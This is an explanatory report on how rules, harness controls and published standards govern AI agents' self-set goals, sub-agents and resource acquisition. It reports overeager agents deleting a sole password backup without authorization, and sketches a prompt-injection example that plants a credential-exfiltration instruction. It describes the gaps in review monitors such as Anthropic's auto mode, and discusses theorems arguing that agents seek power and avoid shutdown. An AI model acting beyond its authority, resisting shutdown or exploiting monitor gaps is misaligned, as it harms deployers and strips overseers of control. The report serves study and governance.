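# Rules on the goals AI agents set themselves, the sub-agents they create and the resources they acquire

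## What AI agents are and what kinds of rule can bind them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human intervention. A typical chatbot of 2023 answered a question and stopped, whereas an agent asked to repair a program reads the files, runs the tests, edits the code and tests again, and the person who set the job may not look until the end. The agent may also take up further tasks, start other agents to help it (sub-agents), and use money, computing power and access that belong to somebody else. Legislatures, public agencies, developers (the companies that make the models and agents) and deployers (the companies and people that put agents to work) all make rules for this behavior, and those rules differ greatly in force.

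The term "agent" has no agreed definition. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile of seven capacities, including having goals, planning, learning from results and acting without outside control. On their account, a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency and a coding agent has much more. The narrower definition is more useful for writing rules because it explains the basic difficulty, which is that nobody can approve an agent's list of actions in advance when no such list exists until the agent has acted.

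This report uses one example throughout. A company rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider for $100,000 a month. It tells an agent to cut the bill by a fifth within three months and gives it a login to the cloud account. The company gives no other instructions, and nobody has written down which servers matter, what the agent may spend to reach the goal, or whom it should consult.

### How an agent works

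The AI model at the centre of an agent cannot touch a server. It takes in text and produces text, and a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes much the same cycle for its Claude models. Applied to the cloud bill, it runs like this:

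1. The harness assembles a prompt: the company's instruction, any standing instructions from the developer or deployer, a description of each available tool, and the history so far.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a request to list every server with its monthly cost.
3. The harness checks whether its settings allow that tool call. If they do, it runs the call.
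4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model, which chooses the next action.
5. The cycle ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it.

In a small example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, reruns the tests successfully and reports back. This takes three rounds of tool use. Larger jobs take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says they could take hundreds.

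Tokens are the small pieces of text, each coded as a number, that a model reads and writes, and developers commonly charge by the token. Computing power is the processor time that the model uses to handle tokens, plus any that the agent's own programs use. Permissions are the settings that determine which tools an agent may use and what it may use them on. Credentials are the passwords, keys and other proofs of identity that give the agent access to further systems.

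A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When a long job approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. This is one reason to be wary of a restriction stated only in an early message. A three-month job will outgrow the window many times, and the restriction may be lost or changed when the history is shortened.

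Two further properties of the loop make rules hard to draft. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that the same agent can take different paths through the same task, and that each step changes the meaning of later ones. Reading a customer database and sending an email may each be harmless, but an email written just after reading the database may be a leak. A check that looks at one step at a time will miss such a leak.

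The other property is that blocking a tool removes one action but leaves the agent's goal in place. When the harness blocks a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the result of that call. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent that cannot delete a server to save money might instead shrink it to the smallest size available, which saves nearly as much and may cause the same outage.

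### What agents can do in late 2026

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its researchers' coding agents finish a task without human help. In October 2026, the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

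People still often intervene in agents' work. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, describes people setting research priorities, judging results and deciding whether to deploy systems. That may well be accurate, but it covers the large decisions and leaves open who makes the many small ones within a task, where an agent would take on a new goal or sub-agent.

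METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent should succeed at a chosen rate, such as half the time. METR updated its results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

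This unevenness matters for the cloud bill. Software can check the size of the bill, so cutting it is the sort of work agents are getting good at. But the bill doesn't show whether a particular saving was worth the risk to the company's website, which is a matter of judgment.

Agents also work in groups. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents includes a tool for starting sub-agents, alongside those for reading files and searching the web. OpenAI's researchers often run several agent sessions at once, though Fortune found only a few users comfortable with large numbers. Agents can be expensive to run, whether in groups or alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put spending on coding agents by the heaviest users among researchers at up to $23,000 a day, which is more than the $20,000 that the agent in the example has to save each month. Cooperative AI Foundation's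 *New Memo* warns that interactions between agents from different companies pose system-wide risks that current risk-management frameworks cannot contain.

### Four kinds of rule

A "rule" can be a statute, a government handbook, a developer's description of good conduct or a spending cap in the harness. All four can express the same limit, such as "do not spend more than $500 without asking", but they have different makers and very different effects when an agent exceeds it.

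| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who enforces it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, courts, and regulators with delegated powers | Regulators, prosecutors and courts, often after a private lawsuit | Fines, damages, orders to stop, sometimes criminal penalties |
| Official guidance | Public agencies and standards bodies | Usually nobody directly | No penalty in itself, though a court may count it as evidence of carelessness |
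| A developer's published standard | The company that makes the model | The same company, through training and testing | The developer may retrain or restrict the model; outsiders need a contract or a law to force its hand |
| A hard limit in software | Whoever builds or configures the harness, or runs the system the agent is trying to use | The software, at the moment of action | The action fails |

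Law binds people and companies. Nobody can fine an agent, so a law affects one only by giving its developer or deployer a reason to control it. Deployers have legal duties even if no statute mentions AI. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues for basing the global governance of agents on existing international law that is not specific to AI. Law's main weakness here is that it often takes effect only after the harm is done, and a court that awards damages for a deleted archive cannot restore it.

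Official guidance is even less binding, at least formally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Guidance becomes more binding when a contract or statute refers to it, and a company that ignored well-known advice may find it harder to defend its conduct in court.

A developer's published standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, sets out how the company's models should behave. The developer trains the model towards the standard, which makes the described conduct more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A deployer can add instructions in the prompt, but these don't guarantee conduct either. In Codex, for example, the harness starts each session by inserting a message that describes the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that commands can reach, and tells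 the model when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox is meant to enforce its limits whatever the model does, while the instruction to ask works only if the model follows it.

Hard limits are attractive because they work even if the model does not follow its instructions. In Anthropic's toolkit, a deployer can list tools that run without approval and tools that never run. In the default mode, any other tool call goes to an approval step, and if the deployer has not built one, the harness blocks the call. The deployer can also cap the number of tool-use rounds and the spending in dollars. The spending cap includes what sub-agents spend. Once the total reaches the cap, the agent cannot start more sub-agents, and the harness stops any still running in the background. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* adds automatic monitoring, shutdown and identity tags for agents to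 the list of technical controls.

These limits have gaps. Anthropic's two caps apply only if the deployer sets them, although the company recommends a budget for agents in regular use. Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Bolin says that tools from outside servers have to supply their own safeguards, so a company that linked its cloud account to Codex through such a server could not count on the sandbox to protect it. The sources also define "turn" differently. Anthropic uses it for one round of the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A policy that allowed an agent fifty turns could therefore permit far more activity under Bolin's definition than under Anthropic's.

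The deployer also has to do much of the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the controls that come with several agent toolkits against those a deployer has to add. For both OpenAI's and Anthropic's toolkits, the deployer has to add controls that include a lineage record, which traces what came from where, and a way to narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another. A small company that installs an agent quickly will probably have neither.

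A deeper limitation is that software is good at enforcing only what someone can state exactly, such as a list of tools or a maximum number of calls per minute. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) accepts that such controls work for operational matters but proposes a different check for acts with serious consequences. It would leave the agent's planning alone and require evidence from an independent, authoritative source at the point where an irreversible effect would occur. In the cloud bill example, an agent might be allowed to delete an old archive only after the legal department's records system confirmed that the company had no duty to keep it. This seems a sensible place for a check, but someone must first work out which acts are irreversible, and that takes considerable work in a large cloud account.

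### What the cloud-bill instruction leaves open

Suppose the agent starts work on Monday. By the afternoon it has found forty idle servers and run into four questions its instruction does not cover.

- **May it take up other aims?** While reading the bills, the agent notices that the company pays for software licences nobody uses. They are not part of the cloud bill. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* counts "setting their own goals" among the things people expect of agents, whereas Chai and Railton find that people still specify most end goals and that agents are free only to form sub-goals and plans. Cancelling the licences would be a self-set goal, one that no instruction asked for and the task does not require. Switching off idle servers plainly would not.
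- **May it start helpers?** Twelve departments share the account, and twelve sub-agents would finish the survey sooner. Each would use computing power, and each would need some access to the account, perhaps less than the first agent has.
- **May it buy or obtain things?** Cloud providers commonly give discounts to customers who commit to one or three years of use. Such a commitment could deliver much of the saving in an afternoon, and would bind the company long after the three months are up. The agent might also find that it needs an administrator's credentials to see part of the bill.
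- **When must it ask?** If it asks about every idle server, the company has forty interruptions and little reason to use an agent. If it never asks, the first anyone hears of a mistake may be when the payroll system, idle for most of the month, fails to start on payday.

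## When a goal counts as the agent's own

It was easy to see that cancelling the unused licences would be a self-set goal and switching off the idle servers would not. Harder cases need exact definitions and a test.

A given goal is what a person or organisation has asked the agent to achieve, here the smaller cloud bill. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that the agent adopts because it serves the given goal, such as finding out which servers are idle. A self-set goal is neither. Two questions, taken in order, sort most cases:

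1. Does an instruction entail the aim? If the company had added "and send finance a weekly summary", the summary would be part of the given goal.
2. If not, does the given goal need the aim? If it does, the aim is a subgoal. If it doesn't, the aim is self-set.

A workable reading of "need" is that the aim belongs to a plan for reaching the given goal, and that the plan would fall short if the agent dropped the aim without replacing it. Cancelling the licences doesn't meet this test because they are on a different bill. Requiring strict necessity would be too demanding, because hardly any single step is indispensable. For example, the agent could keep one idle server and shrink another instead.

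The instruction also has to come from a person with the authority to give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety check in the company's coding agent, explains that when an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the hand-off takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks authorised to the sub-agent. Without this requirement, an agent could make its own goal count as an assigned one by delegating it.

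The vaguer the instruction, the more goals count as subgoals under the test. If the company had written "look after our cloud account", nearly everything the agent might do there would count as one. Even under a precise instruction, money, credentials and computing power are hard to classify because they help with almost any task. That observation is behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate aims. An agent can therefore often truthfully present getting more of these resources as a subgoal.

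### Four hard cases

Removing idle servers is a subgoal, but that settles less than it seems to, because an agent can pursue a reasonable subgoal through an act that nobody authorised. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define such acts formally. Let A be the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Then an action *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ A, and *op* either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive.

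Their main example is a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Of the four coding agents they show, three deleted the backup. Deleting old files was a fair subgoal of tidying, but deleting this backup was outside A.

Qu and colleagues also ran matched scenarios with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped with the passage and overstepped in 17.1% of runs without it. They take this mainly as a warning to test designers, since an agent that reads its limits in the prompt is not working them out for itself. The result also gives the company a good reason to include an instruction such as "switch servers off, but delete nothing" in the prompt. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark,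 found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across several agents and models. Its scenarios were designed to draw out this behavior, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work.

Renegotiating the contract with the cloud provider is harder to classify, because it depends on how much the agent can save elsewhere. The agent has to save $20,000 a month. If the idle servers cost $12,000, it must find another $8,000, and a lower price is an obvious source. If they cost $25,000, switching them off meets the target, and renegotiating would pursue savings that nobody requested. Renegotiation can therefore start as a subgoal and become a self-set goal once other savings meet the target. One could read "by a fifth" as "by at least a fifth", and the company would probably welcome the extra money. But it might not want a three-year commitment, and a login to the account doesn't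 give the agent authority to sign one.

The agent needs to check the bill once after the three months end, because the invoice for the third month will probably arrive in the fourth, and the agent needs it to confirm that it succeeded. It doesn't need to keep watching the bill after that, and doing so looks like a goal it set itself, since the instruction has a deadline.

Finally, suppose the agent finds a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open. Closing it saves nothing and no instruction mentions security, so fixing the flaw is a self-set goal, even though most companies would welcome it. A goal is self-set if it falls outside the instructions, whether or not it is a good one. Reporting the flaw is a much smaller step than fixing it, because a mistaken report wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken fix could cut customers off from files they are supposed to reach.

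### Mistakes, planted instructions and goals formed in training

An agent can pursue something the people it works for didn't want without inventing a new aim as it works. It may have misread the instruction, taking "by a fifth" for "to a fifth" and cutting $80,000 of services. An attacker may also have planted the aim through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a server's description might contain an instruction to email the account's credentials to an outside address.

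Training may also have instilled the aim before the company used the agent. If training rewarded ever-smaller bills, the agent might keep cutting them after reaching the target, in this account and every other. One version of this is goal misgeneralisation, where a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong objective.

All of these aims count as self-set if we ask only the two questions. To tell them apart, we also have to ask where each aim came from. Anthropic similarly sorts dangerous actions by cause: overeager help, honest mistakes about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a misaligned model, typically one with a goal of its own. The company wrote that it was not seeing the last of these in practice at the time. The causes can be hard to separate. In one incident from Anthropic's own log, an agent deleted shared copies of code after misinterpreting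 an instruction. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, though "honest mistake" would fit about as well.

The right fix depends heavily on the cause. Clearer wording can prevent a misreading and filters can catch some planted text, but a deployer can do little about a goal formed in training except restrict the agent or stop using it. The cause matters much less when the agent is about to act, because Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action.

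### Who decides when, and who decides what

An agent that works only when someone prompts it has fewer occasions to invent work than a background agent, which keeps working when nobody is at the keyboard. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, an article about OpenAI's Codex, sorts background agents by whether the agent decides when it acts next and whether it decides what to do then. Claude Code's /loop command comes close to covering all four combinations, depending on what the user types after it.

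| Who decides when | Who decides what | Product or setting | Applied to the cloud bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | /loop with an interval and an instruction; Codex Automations | Every hour, list the servers that have gone idle |
| Agent | Person | /loop with an instruction only; /goal | Keep cutting until the forecast bill is under $80,000 |
| Person | Agent, from a fixed list | /loop with an interval only | Every hour, find some useful upkeep to do |
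| Agent | Agent | /loop with nothing after it (from a fixed list); Codex's planned Persistent mode | Wake when it seems useful and find something to do |

If the user gives no interval, Claude waits between one minute and one hour after each round, depending on what it has just observed. With the separate /goal command, the user states a completion condition and Claude works towards it without waiting between turns. After each turn, a second model judges whether the condition has been met. Anthropic notes that this model runs no commands and sees only what has appeared in the conversation, so it could accept a forecast that the agent had miscalculated. Setting a goal this way doesn't change the agent's permissions.

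If the user gives no instruction, Claude works through a list that Anthropic wrote. It continues unfinished work, deals with reviewers' comments and failed tests on the current code change, and looks for bugs or code to simplify when nothing else is pending. Anthropic says that Claude starts no new initiatives outside this list and takes irreversible actions only when they continue something already authorised. Claude is therefore choosing among tasks the developer set, although looking for bugs still leaves it a lot of room to find its own work.

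The article describes the last row of the table as empty until Persistent mode, which was still unreleased in August 2026. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* reported that the feature would let Codex create its own follow-up tasks. The article seems to give OpenAI a little too much credit, since /loop with nothing after it at least half fits the row, and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that by late September ChatGPT's Dots could also suggest or complete next steps. The article also gives no example for the third row. It says the agent chooses the timing of a Claude Code routine that tidies the agent's memory every 24 hours, once five sessions have built up. But code fixes both the schedule and the work, so the routine belongs in the first row, with the developer as the person.

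Only the question of what to do is directly relevant to self-set goals. An agent that starts itself every two minutes to check a server may run up a large bill, but its only goal is the one the company gave it. An agent that a person starts once a week without instructions may come up with several new goals.

The two questions leave out who decides when the work is over, which is what makes it hard to monitor spending. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) lists the stop condition among the things a person can hand off, along with the check on the result, the trigger and the prompt. By default, a recurring /loop task expires after seven days, but a user who wants to limit a /goal has to write something like "stop after 20 turns" into the condition.

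### A stack of goals

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a fuller answer to which goals an agent may adopt. The paper, from July, is a design that nobody has yet reported building. Each agent would carry five layers of goals, which for the cloud bill might look like this:

- G₀, a fixed safety constitution: never switch off the record of the agent's actions.
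- G₁, the founding mission: run the company's cloud account economically.
- G₂, the owner's goal: cut the bill by a fifth within three months.
- G₃, an improvement objective that the agent derives from experience: get better at predicting which servers are safe to switch off.
- G₄, the current task: survey the marketing department's servers.

Lower layers may narrow higher ones but not override them. The current task could limit this week's cuts to test servers, but it could not reduce the required saving to a tenth. Oddly, this order would rank the agent's own objective (G₃) above G₄, which will often be whatever a person has just asked for. Elsewhere Yang lists the task before the improvement objective, which seems safer, though the paper doesn't present that list as a ranking.

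When the owner sets no new goal, Yang lets the agent derive a subgoal from experience and adopt it without asking. The subgoal must fall within the goals above it, add no permissions, have measurable success criteria and a time or spending limit, and be reversible. The owner must approve any change to the agent's mission, privacy policy, intended users, maximum autonomy or effects on the outside world. In idle time, the agent may only do work that fits its mission and budget, such as rerunning failed tasks and looking for contradictions in its memory.

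"Subgoal" is broader here than in the two-question test, since nobody asked the agent to improve its predictions and the company's target may not require it. In effect, Yang's conditions allow some self-set goals without sign-off. Watching the bill indefinitely would fail because it has no limit, but checking it monthly for a year might pass. Closing the exposed storage folder adds no permissions, is easy to measure and takes a minute to undo, so whether the agent may adopt that goal depends on whether "run the account economically" includes keeping the account secure, which people could dispute.

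### Which of the conditions software can check

Permissions are the easiest to check. Software can compare the agent's permissions before and after it adopts the aim and refuse any addition. This gives less protection if the original permissions were broad. For example, a login that can already delete every server in the account needs no extra permission to do so. Time and spending limits are also easy to check, since they need only a clock and a meter. Yang puts these controls outside the agent's reach, so the agent can request more but cannot change the limits itself.

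A program can only partly check measurability. It can confirm that an aim comes with a number and read that number, but it can't tell whether the number captures what the company wants. For example, "a forecast bill under $80,000" is measurable, but deleting all the backups might achieve it.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on what the agent is working on. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without further review, partly because standard software keeps the earlier versions. Actions in a cloud account can be harder to undo. Restarting a server is simple, and a program can confirm that the restart worked, but if the payroll system was off on payday, restarting it doesn't undo the harm. A program could enforce a list of actions that people had judged reversible, but whoever wrote the list would have to consider such consequences.

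Staying inside the higher goals is the hardest condition, because it requires a judgment about what people meant. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews riskier tool calls in place of a person. That model has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter requirement than being related to the user's goal. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, but that is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic has since made this kind of check standard on several of its plans, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.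 The check is probably good enough to reduce interruptions, but not good enough to be the only protection for a company's archives.

### What a rule on goals can regulate

Yang's design would store a signed statement of the agent's goals. An inspector who read it would learn what the owner had asked for, which may differ from what the model is pursuing. The inspector can also see the agent's written plans, its tool calls and their results.

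Written plans are useful but easy to trust too much. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the reviewing model sees a session, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. Including those messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, but without them the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of the thing it is about to delete or made it up. Anthropic also accepts that monitoring an agent's reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless, and treats this as complementary to reviewing actions.

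A rule that forbade agents to have goals of their own would therefore be close to unenforceable. A more practical rule could require the agent to record which instruction or parent task each new task serves before starting work on it. To cancel the licences, the agent would have to record the cancellation as part of cutting the cloud bill, and anyone who opened the bill could see that the licences weren't on it. An agent might still write a plausible but false justification, but a reviewer could find the false entry and the deployer could be held responsible for it.

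The other practical choice is to regulate acts, whatever the motive. Qu and colleagues' definition works this way, since it excludes any intention the agent never carries out. If two agents delete the same archive without authority, the breach is the same even if one did it to save money and the other from a habit formed in training. This approach leaves a gap when every individual act is within scope. Suppose an agent always chooses the same supplier when several are equally cheap. No single purchase would look wrong, so the company would have little reason to investigate. The preference would show up only across many customers' accounts, and the developer is much more likely to see it than any one deployer.

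## The argument that agents will seek resources whatever their goals

Money, credentials and computing power are useful for almost any task, so some researchers argue that a capable enough agent will tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever its goal is. They conclude that giving an agent a harmless goal does not make it harmless.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) set out the idea in terms of "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include drives to improve oneself, protect one's goals from modification, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone feels an urge to fill out a tax return, but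 most people have reason to do it whatever else they want.

Applied to today's agents, the argument has four steps:

1. An agent pursues a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, more helpers and continued operation.
3. A capable agent will notice this and act on it.
4. People therefore need to limit what agents acquire, even when the given goal is harmless.

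The agent cutting the cloud bill would work faster with an administrator's credentials and twelve sub-agents, and it can't finish the task if someone switches it off. The same is true of an agent with an unrelated goal, such as writing a market report. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Bostrom's remark that even agents that place no value on their own survival would usually care about it to some degree as a means to their goals. Bostrom also held that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a more intelligent agent won't necessarily be more restrained.

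### The mathematical version

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument its best-known mathematical form. They model the world as a set of states, like the positions in a board game, and a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The POWER of a state is then, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

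POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, V* is the total reward that the best policy collects from s onwards, and E is the average over some chosen distribution of reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is near 0, only the next step or so matters, and when it is near 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an amount per step.

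For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a landing with one room off it, and the right door onto a landing with three. The agent stays for good in whichever room it enters. We don't know its goal, so we give each of the four rooms an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

On the right-hand landing, the best plan is to enter whichever of the three rooms has the highest reward, M. The plan earns the landing's own reward once and then M at every later step. After discounting, those later rewards add up to γM / (1 − γ). Subtracting the landing's reward from the total and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ leaves M, so the POWER of this landing is the average value of M. The highest of three such random rewards averages 3/4. The left-hand landing leads to only one such reward, which averages 1/2, so that landing has less POWER.

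Suppose the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, so the moment on the landing makes no difference. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so the door on the right is the better choice three times in four. The agent doesn't have to like options or power to choose that door, because the best room is usually behind it.

The result doesn't depend on picking the rewards that way. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward on the right. By "most", Turner and colleagues mean that at least as many reshufflings of a given set of rewards favor the choice with more options as favor the other.

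Shutdown resembles the left door because it leads to a single state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent maximizing its long-run average reward will avoid such a state if it has several others to settle in. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble its actual score.

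The theorems establish less about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Gaining POWER is also not always the best choice. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about an early version of the results, described one of its links between POWER and good choices as "a bit tautological". The later paper gives a counterexample in which one route leads to a state with three possible outcomes and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is better only when the third outcome is the best, which is true for a third of goals. For the rest, it is a detour. An agent would make the same sort of detour if it spent a week obtaining administrator's credentials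 that it turned out not to need.

### Real agents are not single-minded optimisers

The theorems describe optimal agents. Turner and colleagues accept that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, as their model assumes it can. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading. The model also assumes that a trained agent pursues the reward used to train it. According to a footnote in one version of the paper, this is roughly true for chess when only winning is rewarded, but sometimes it isn't true at all.

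Turner and Tadepalli reply in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency doesn't require optimality. The agent only needs to be retargetable, which means roughly that changing some setting, such as its goal, redirects it from one outcome to another. The two-door example illustrates why. Suppose the agent finds the best room only half the time and otherwise tosses a coin to choose a door. It goes right in three quarters of the first group of cases and half of the second, or 62.5% overall. Bad planning weakens the tendency without removing it. An agent that ignored its goal entirely would not show the tendency, but it would not be useful either.

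A harder problem for the argument is that agents may have several goals at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together.

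Thorstad thinks language models are already somewhat like this. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence about agents, since answering a hypothetical question is very different from carrying out a task with login access to a system. The coding agents that deleted the password backup in Qu and colleagues' test, for example, could probably have explained why that was a bad idea.

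Training can also teach an agent to value a means to a goal for its own sake. Thorstad discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that a model trained on text about nearly everything people know is much less likely to make that mistake. His argument seems right about keys but is less reassuring about money, because plenty of that text praises people for accumulating it.

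Still, Thorstad's objection seriously weakens the claim that agents will seek resources "whatever their goals". An agent that cares about staying within its authority has a reason to leave the administrator's credentials alone. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since he says only that the drives appear unless something counteracts them. Much of the disagreement is then about how reliably training counteracts them. Incidents in which agents have exceeded their instructions are better evidence on that question than any theorem.

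### What "most goals" means

The two-door result treats every way of sharing out the rewards as equally likely, but designers don't choose an agent's goals at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems leave out the designers, when we want to know how agents will behave given the choices designers actually make. Results about goals chosen without judgment show at most that designers should use judgment. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward the wrong kind of power-seeking.

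The number of outcomes also depends on how one divides them up. Thorstad's 2026 paper replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but, say, count sheep. Similarly, in the two-door example, if nine sheep-counting rooms replace the one room on the left, each with its own random reward, the left door becomes the better choice three times in four.

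Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. If agents would head for Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would treat all the sheep-counting rooms as the same, as seems far more likely, counting states is a poor guide to what they would do. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict that agents will resist shutdown, but a weaker one to the ordinary observation that a switched-off agent can't finish its job.

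Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* grants the assumption that goals are random and works out what follows for a superintelligent agent called Sia. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favor either one, whatever the acts are. This doesn't refute the argument that agents will seek resources, because a resource is useful mainly for later choices, and no later choices follow a one-off decision.

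When one choice leads to others, Gallow finds three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or allow more choices later. The last bias sends the agent through the right-hand door. Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards resources or survival. In his example, Sia chooses between a safe exit and a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives the roulette, she gets the same choice again. The exit ends the game, but a round of roulette usually leads to another choice. Most possible plans therefore begin with roulette, so if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

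An agent that uses a company's cloud account to commit to three years of discounted servers acquires computing power. But it also reduces the company's options, because the company can't then move cheaply to another provider. An agent that wanted to keep options open would refuse the deal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He compares positions by the lotteries an agent could bring about from each one, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. L(A) is the set of lotteries available from position A.

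- If L(A) contains everything in L(B) and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B.
- If L(A) extends L(B) in every direction, an agent with random goals is almost certain to choose A, and would run some small risk to get there.

Extra money, energy or computing power could give an agent more options without removing any, although Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". His other result limits how much anyone can predict from this. Most real choices open some options and close others, so neither alternative includes everything the other offers, and often they can't be ranked by power without considering the agent's goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which an agent with a login to one company's cloud account does not have.

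The random distribution matters less than this suggests for a company deciding what to allow, because the company can look at the instructions people really give, such as "cut the bill", "fix the failing tests" or "research these suppliers". Wider access and more computing power would make nearly all of these tasks easier, which is clear without a theorem. The philosophers' objections are much more damaging to forecasts about superintelligent agents with unknown goals, and most of them were aimed at those forecasts.

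### Useful to have, but not always worth getting

Bostrom argued that because resources would help agents, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. An agent also has to weigh what it would take to get something, the chance of failure and what else it could be doing.

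Goals with a clear end make this objection stronger. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own intelligence would only delay the delivery. Most tasks people give agents are closer to delivering milk than to conquest. The agent working on the cloud bill has three months to reach a target of $80,000 a month, and it would probably miss the deadline if it spent two of those months acquiring capabilities.

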